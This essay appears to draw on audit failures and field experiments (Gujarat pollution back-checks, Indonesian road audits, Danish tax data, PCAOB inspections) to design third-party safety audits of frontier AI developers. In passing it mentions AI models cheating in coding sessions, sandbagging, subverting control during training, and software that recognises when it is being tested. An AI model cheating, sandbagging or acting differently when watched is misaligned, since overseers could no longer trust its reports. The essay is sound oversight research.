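Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the seller's controls, such as limits on who can open customers' files. The startup Delve sells software that helps companies get these reports quickly. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve fabricated evidence and sent its customers to audit firms that approved reports without real testing.

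A group of former customers calling itself DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that the startup supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group also claims that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

These are allegations, and similar wording alone doesn't prove fraud, because auditors use templates. But the descriptions of each company's tests and the faults found should differ. An investigator could settle much of the dispute by choosing 20 of the companies at random and asking people who supposedly attended the board meetings whether those meetings took place. If the accusers are right, customers relied on reports of checks that nobody had made.

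### What the failures have in common

Five mechanisms recur in these cases, though not every case has all of them:

- The client pays. Andersen kept a client that it thought might be worth $100 million a year, and factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid.
- Paper stands in for measurement. The Nimrod's safety case called leaks improbable while the maintenance records listed about 40 a year, and some of New York's bias audits used random numbers.
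- Visits are predictable. Factories often had weeks to prepare, and Volkswagen's software could recognize an emissions test because regulators had published the procedure. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker in factories, where surprise visits made no clear difference to the number of violations reported.
- The scope is narrow. Auditors at Rana Plaza didn't assess the building, and New York's employers decide whether their own tools need an audit.
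- Nothing follows from a bad finding. Andersen removed the specialist who objected, Rana Plaza's factories reopened after the engineer's warning, and an employer in New York can satisfy the audit law by publishing a bad result and changing nothing.

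## Audits that kept their substance, and what was measured

Showing that an audit works is harder than recognizing a failed one after a fire or a bankruptcy, because someone has to measure the same thing as the auditors and compare the results. Researchers have done this for factory pollution in India, road building in Indonesia and income tax in Denmark. Inspectors have reviewed US financial audits since the Enron scandal, but they have no equally good measurement to compare their findings with.

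### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

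Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

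Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the rules for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where or when.
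- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

An auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have had about an 89% chance of being back-checked on at least one. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, to measure the accuracy of the ordinary system.

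The ordinary audits were very inaccurate. The limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met it. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more plants with very low emissions than the auditors had reported. An auditor doing a client a favor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but one who hasn't measured anything might well write down a number that won't attract attention.

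Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors reported about 84% of readings within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks. The reform reduced this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting 39% of soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

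### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. The evidence for a reduction is reasonably good, but its size is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affect the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

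Better audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and were still over the limit afterward. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was most likely to act against them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's power disconnected in more than 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

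Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't assign it at random. The changes probably also depended on one another. Auditors who were only paid more could take the money and carry on as before, and back-checks alone would leave them dependent on clients who prefer lenient auditors.

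The reform also didn't solve the problem of missing reports. In both years about three in ten plants submitted none, with little difference between the groups, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to report. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

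### Digging up roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly picked subdistricts that together contained 283 of the villages, and the study's field staff told those villages before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

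Olken calculated the missing spending on each road as the difference between the village's accounts and an estimate of what the road had really cost. To make the estimate, engineers dug ten 40-centimeter-square holes at random places in each road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages.

Some material disappears even when nobody steals it, because sand blows off trucks and rocks sink into the ground. Olken therefore built four short test roads, recorded everything that went into them, and had engineers measure them the same way. This showed how much material would seem to be missing from a road when nobody had stolen any. As with a planted flaw, the method works because the researcher already knows the right answer.

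In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the main road materials and labor was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The 8.5-percentage-point difference was just short of conventional statistical significance, but including related work such as drains and retaining walls raised it to 9.1 points and made it significant. One analysis of the road spending alone gave only 4.8 points, so "about eight" is a fair but approximate summary.

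The prices in the villages' accounts were almost perfectly accurate. All the missing money came from claiming more material and labor than went into the road. Anyone could check the price of gravel by asking a supplier, but checking the quantity required digging into the road.

Most of the effect came from villages expecting an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

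The auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but mostly faults in procedure, such as badly kept ledgers (50%) or purchases without proper bidding (38%). These faults weren't enough to prove theft, which may explain why almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. But villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, while the auditors' scores for the road itself didn't predict missing money. An AI auditor shouldn't dismiss a developer's messy records, or assume that a visit to inspect the developer's systems will reveal more.

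Audits also shifted some of the corruption into hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Project officials gave more jobs to their relatives. Audits seemed to reduce missing money most where the village head faced an election within two years, another sign that findings matter more when someone stands to lose something because of them.

Olken also tried getting villagers to monitor the projects. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials explained their spending, but missing spending fell only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials.

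### Income that somebody else reports

The Danish tax agency often has a second source for the figures it checks. Employers, banks and others report what they paid people, and the agency uses these reports to fill in most of each tax return in advance. If a worker deletes half of a salary from the form, a computer will almost certainly catch the change by comparing the form with the employer's report. The agency gets no similar report about a plumber's cash jobs.

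Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, measured how tax evasion varies with third-party reporting. A tax agency took a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited half of them, whether or not their returns looked suspicious. Taxpayers didn't know about the audits when they filed. Evasion was close to zero for income reported by third parties but substantial for self-reported income. The 2010 working paper of the same title put the rates at 0.3% and 37%.

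The following year, the agency sent randomly chosen employees letters warning of a possible or certain audit. The letters affected the income that people reported themselves, but not the income that third parties had already reported. Auditors therefore seem most useful where no independent record exists, although they also have the least evidence there.

The study has two important limits. The tax auditors could only count the evasion they found, so the true rates may be higher, especially for cash that left no trace. US officials once tried to correct for this by multiplying some of their auditors' findings by 3.28, a figure that came largely from asking taxpayers in 1976. The agency in the study assigned audits and letters at random, but not kinds of income, so some of the difference could be due to the types of people who have self-reported income.

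Third-party reports are also of little use if the third party helps the taxpayer cheat. The working paper argues that such collusion is hard to sustain in large companies with proper business records, but possible in small ones.

### Inspecting financial auditors

After Enron, Congress set up the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of public companies. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors examine some of a firm's audits, mostly those that look risky. The most serious findings are that the auditor didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion, and these go in Part I.A of a public report.

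This differs from a back-check in Gujarat because the inspectors judge whether the auditor did enough work and don't normally count the company's inventory again. The accounts an auditor approves can be accurate or false whether or not inspectors record a deficiency in the audit. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit industry, correctly points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings aren't meant to be a comprehensive assessment.

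Researchers have found signs that inspections help. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared auditors whose inspections began at different times. After inspections began, investors reacted more strongly to the profits that the auditors' clients announced, presumably because they trusted the figures more.

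These measures are indirect, because nobody independently checked whether the accounts were accurate. An auditor who fears inspectors might issue more warnings without being any better at spotting companies in trouble, and investors can trust figures that are wrong.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Inspections are much less effective when a firm knows which audits will be examined. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits to be inspected. A former PCAOB employee brought information when he joined KPMG, and an employee still at the PCAOB later leaked more. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the listed audits and improved the files after the firm had signed its opinions.

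KPMG reported the leak in 2017 after one of its partners raised the alarm. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams. KPMG auditors had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by changing a setting, which let a few pass with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

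Inspectors could learn little about KPMG's other audits from the improved files, for the same reason that a high score on leaked test questions is poor evidence of how someone would do on new ones. It would have helped to add some audits to the list at the last minute and check whether the firm did worse on those. The law made the inspectors independent of the firms they inspected, but one of them still wanted a job at KPMG.

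### The fall in deficiencies to 8%

The latest inspection results raise the opposite question, whether the inspectors have become too lenient. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
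| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four (the "Big Four") together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is skeptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Big Four rate fell from 20% to 8%, whereas extending the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became softer, or the audits selected were easier.

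Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected to draft reports. His evidence is the dates on the reports. All four had the same date the previous year, but this time the first two were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which might mean that some firms were still disputing their findings. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

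Other figures weaken Kramer's case somewhat. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks next to the rates for 2022 or 2023. Inspectors also still found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from over 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But the brokerage figure doesn't address his suspicion that the biggest firms get special treatment.

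Comparing the draft reports with the final ones could settle the question, as could having new inspectors examine a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first result. The public can't do either, but Kramer notes that a company's audit committee, the directors who deal with its auditor, can ask the auditor what changed between the draft and final reports.

The PCAOB is in a weak position. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that it lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In August 2026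 it was about to close the office that represents investors' interests, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments when deciding which clients and topics to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let inspectors cover more audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over what gets inspected. The board is still pursuing enforcement, and Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, lists the new units, one of which is called "super intelligence". Still, a government that can cut an inspector's budget and replace its board can weaken inspections without changing any auditing rules.

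### Looking for AI's core sample

Each of the three audits had a second source for the disputed number: the college's reading in Gujarat, the hole in the road in Java, and the employer's report in Denmark. The people under audit couldn't choose that source or easily change what it showed. None of the three methods depended on finding unusually honest auditors. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest when the rules changed.

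Auditors can check claims about a model's ordinary behavior by sampling its logs. Suppose a developer reports that its model cheats in 1% of internal coding sessions. If the developer has committed to its logs, an auditor can pick 1,000 sessions at random and have people grade them again. If they find cheating in 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, then either the developer's figure is wrong or the developer defined cheating differently. The auditor can also re-run some of the model's answers to check that the logs are genuine.

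Compute budgets are an even closer match to Olken's roads, because both involve comparing claimed spending with actual spending. The Indonesian results suggest that a developer that wanted to exaggerate its safety research would probably report its total chip-hours correctly, since a cloud provider could contradict it, and inflate the share that went to safety. The auditor should therefore spend less time on the total and more on checking what individual jobs did.

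Cloud bills and victims' reports of incidents can also give auditors some of the third-party evidence that employers' reports provide in Denmark. But some cloud providers own large stakes in the AI developers they serve, so assuming they won't help a developer cheat is less safe than assuming a large employer won't help one of its workers cheat.

Core samples are a poor way to find rare dangers. Ten holes are enough for a road because builders who skimp on gravel usually do it along the whole length. If all the missing gravel came from 1% of the road, ten random holes would miss that stretch about 90% of the time. An AI model's worst behavior may occur mostly in far fewer than 1% of its sessions, or may not have happened yet.

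### What doesn't carry over

Gujarat's limit for soot stayed at 150 milligrams throughout the experiment, so readings from 2009 and 2010 could be compared directly. AI developers revise their danger thresholds and replace tests that have become too easy for their models. If a developer's results improve between two audits, the auditor has to find out whether the model, the test or the threshold changed.

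The other large difference is sample size. Researchers could compare 473 plants, 608 villages and tens of thousands of taxpayers, but only a few companies build frontier models. If regulators tried a new audit system on three of six developers, and each of those three then reported more problems than any of the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Any weaker result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A researcher could learn more by randomly assigning back-checks to individual claims within each company, though an auditor who expects back-checks on some claims may become more careful about all of them. Duflo and colleagues saw signs of this in Gujarat, where auditors who had recently faced a back-check also reported more accurately at ordinary plants.

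Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace each other. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could take the same readings with the same equipment. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and a new auditor needs time to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields like finance, and the same probably applies to AI. Longer assignments would give auditors time to learn the systems, but auditors could also grow friendly with the client.

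A complete audit in Gujarat cost about $900, and a college could repeat its readings in a day or so. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic AI audit might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Repeating a fifth of such audits from scratch would be expensive, but a back-check can repeat just part of an audit. Regrading a few hundred transcripts or re-running one short test costs far less, and an auditor who can't predict which part will be repeated has a reason to do all of it properly.

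## Designing an AI safety audit that keeps its substance

Pollution audits in Gujarat improved when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. AI companies and legislators began deciding the same questions for AI audits in 2026, so we can now compare the options using actual audit terms.

### The arrangements of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,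 Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the ones Stan lists. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

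Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave input on the wording of the Illinois bill.

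Two developers have also let outside evaluators in. Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, desks and access to internal tools in October, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own. The terms differ considerably:

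| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
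| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is quick and lets the company choose a firm that understands its systems. But it gives the auditor the same reason to please the client that Enron's auditor had. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company could even hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing.

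Outside funding means an auditor doesn't need a fee from the developer it audits. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. SE Gyges's objection about METR's free use of AI companies' models still applies. Access may give developers even more influence than money does, because an organization that studies frontier models can't do much of its work without them, and a developer can decline to invite it back. METR could probably keep working if it lost one developer's goodwill, but a smaller group might not.

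Someone other than the developer could also choose the auditor, as in Gujarat. The six companies could pay into a fund, and a public body could draw auditors from a list. The main drawback is that the auditor drawn might need months to learn the developer's systems. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. California's register could supply the list, but being on it will be good evidence of competence only if the state sets demanding standards for registration.

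Whoever chooses the auditor has to check for conflicts of interest beyond the fee. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, so readers should ask what else Accenture does for Anthropic or sells using Anthropic's models. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be very useful, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and an audit is supposed to inform people outside the company. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

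OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. A developer has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic. That would be harder if the developer had to give written reasons for each rejection and the auditor could publish the number of people rejected.

### Who sets the scope

A developer that sets the scope can direct the auditor to the systems that matter and protect unrelated secrets, but it can also leave out whatever would make it look bad. An auditor with complete freedom over the scope might spend months on the wrong question. A scope fixed by law is harder to manipulate but quickly becomes outdated.

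OpenAI's pilot shows how much an audit's scope can limit its conclusions. Apollo planned to examine whether models try to subvert control during training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Even if Apollo found no problems in that part of the training, it would learn little about how other models behave inside the company.

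METR's terms at OpenAI are a reasonable compromise for a first attempt. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access.

Under the accord's timetable, companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their safety controls. An auditor may therefore start before there are any standards to audit against, and the company will then write them itself. An early start could be an advantage if the auditor reviews the draft standards and publishes its objections, and if someone else later audits whether the company meets the standards.

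A sensible arrangement is for a law or industry body to set a minimum audit scope that includes models the public can't use, and for the auditor to add to it. The report should list what the auditor wanted to examine but couldn't.

### What access the auditor gets

Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor looking for such problems needs access to internal systems and probably to staff who know where to look.

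OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, criticized the pilot in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) because only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, such as one who knows of an incident missing from the logs.

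OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has some reason to be cautious about security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer that sends an evaluator its training data has to rely on the evaluator's security as well as its own. Keeping the work on company machines avoids much of this risk, though the auditor then has to check that those machines show the same records staff see.

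More access also means more contact with the people under audit. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people above all, but he told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize colleagues who are now almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

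Factory audits provide some support for this worry, since teams with a returning auditor reported 4% fewer violations. METR's record doesn't settle the question yet. METR wrote in May 2026 that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but METR's staff didn't move into Anthropic's offices until five months later.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking regulators who station examiners inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. To limit capture, the embedded staff could collect the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the developer could write the conclusion. This costs more, and those colleagues will need clearance to see the same secrets. The embedded staff could also rotate every year or two, though each new group would take time to become useful.

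### How much is unannounced

An unannounced audit prevents a developer from tidying up the records beforehand. It also disrupts work, and the Joint Commission's hospital visits suggest that surprise can have little effect on behavior. The most useful thing to leave unannounced in an AI audit is probably the choice of log entries to examine, since an auditor can choose them late and request them the same day without interrupting anyone.

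Access like METR's at Anthropic makes this easier, because METR's staff can presumably open many records without asking first. At OpenAI, Transluce must request anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI therefore learns from each request what Transluce is interested in. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse but doesn't stop it from preparing.

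Some notice is reasonable when a check could damage something. An auditor who wants to attack the safeguards on a live product should warn a few senior people without letting the staff who run the safeguards know.

### Who checks the auditor

Back-checks were a central part of Gujarat's reform, but the published terms of the AI arrangements give them little emphasis. OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so the others may not notice if one makes a mistake. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This would work best if at least two of the organizations examined the same evidence separately.

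A second team only needs to repeat part of the audit. If the auditor skipped five of 50 checks, a second team that repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the skipped checks. The oversight body can also plant flaws for the auditor to find.

A second team that repeats an audit needs access to the developer's systems, which the developer may resist. Inspectors of financial audits avoid needing this kind of access by reading the auditor's files instead. This costs less, but it can't reveal that the evidence in the files was false. An AI oversight body should therefore read all of the auditor's files and independently repeat a small part of the work.

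### Who may redact

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR said that this work shouldn't count as auditing.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A report on biological weapons could help someone build one, customers' conversations are private, and publishing training methods could help less careful developers catch up. No responsible auditor could always provide an unredacted report, which is what Chiodo was asking for when he told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety."

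Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." In October, Anthropic promised to redact only within narrow categories fixed in advance and gave up any right to veto METR's publications. But for the assessment that METR published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. It said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, so a lot of the best evidence would fit that description.

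METR could at least tell readers that this had happened. By comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can put more weight on a report with that statement.

Two of OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Verifying what staff say makes sense, but this term lets the company under audit refuse to confirm an embarrassing fact. It helps that Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Some of the most severe risks may arise from these models before the public gets access to them, so readers will miss important evidence. Transluce will give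 its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than withholding them entirely, but the committee belongs to the organization under audit.

A stronger design would let an outsider with access to the full report, such as a regulator or a retired judge with technical advisers, rule on disputed redactions. Each redaction would need a reason and an expiry date, because a training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in a year. The drawbacks are that another person would know the secrets and that there would perhaps be some delay.

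### What must follow a finding

An audit can find a serious problem without leading to any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, is the most thorough attempt so far to count how often developers respond to findings. It covers 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, drawn from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

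Casper and his co-authors classified 211 of these as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of them, or 86%. Only 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on government policy, and only one of those involved binding action.

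A company that gave no public response may still have fixed the flaw, either quietly to avoid helping attackers or without crediting the outsiders who reported it. Some findings may have concerned a model that the company was about to replace. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings that drew no public response, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Classifying the findings also took judgment, and Casper signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. But a fix that nobody can confirm is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on evaluations.

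A public register of findings would settle most of this uncertainty. For every finding, the developer would state within a fixed period whether it had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and the auditor would test any fix. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and similarly recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

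Developers will want time to act on a finding before it becomes public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that allowing this time is one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise, the developer can postpone publication by never finishing the fix. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that a past report was wrong.

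Auditors should report serious findings to people outside the developer's management. Under the accord, an independent board committee oversees findings and responses, but the companies have promised only to aim for a first meeting by the end of January. Auditors could also have the power to stop a release, but they make mistakes. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the auditors at first confidently accused all three innocent models. It might be better for a serious finding to pause the release for two weeks while a second team repeats the decisive test. If that team confirms the finding, the pause would continue until the developer fixes the problem or a regulator overrules the auditor.

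### When the conclusion expires

An audit describes a model, its safeguards and the company's practices during a set period. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and came out on 19 May, about two months after the period it described.

Illinois requires an audit every year. A fixed date is easy to plan for and enforce, but a developer that releases a model every two months would release five between one annual audit and the next. Auditing every release from scratch would be very expensive. Desai describes a cheaper approach from the accounting profession's AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC, which examine a company's controls and run quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

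An expiry date works best when certain events can also end the conclusion early. These should include a more capable model, weaker safeguards, a new internal use that gives the model more freedom to act, a changed danger threshold, and a serious incident. The auditor would then recheck only the parts of the claim that the event affects. For example, if a developer replaces a filter, the auditor has to repeat the attacks on the safeguards but not the accounting of training compute.

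### A one-page specification

No one has tested this whole package on an AI developer. The numbers are starting points that a first round of audits should revise.

1. Claims: The developer states its safety claims in writing. The auditor splits them into parts and marks which ones facts can settle and which need judgment.
2. Appointment: A body outside the developer's control chooses the auditor for three years and pays a fixed fee from a common fund. The auditor publishes its other ties to AI companies, and its staff can't join the developer for a year after the audit.
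3. Scope: The audit covers internal models as well as public ones. The auditor can add questions and publishes any that the developer refuses.
4. Access: The auditor gets the access of the developer's own risk staff, on secure machines, and can talk privately to any employee.
5. Facts: The auditor confirms the model's identity, re-runs the decisive tests, adds held-out ones, and traces outside incident reports into the logs. It chooses samples at random after the developer has committed to its records.
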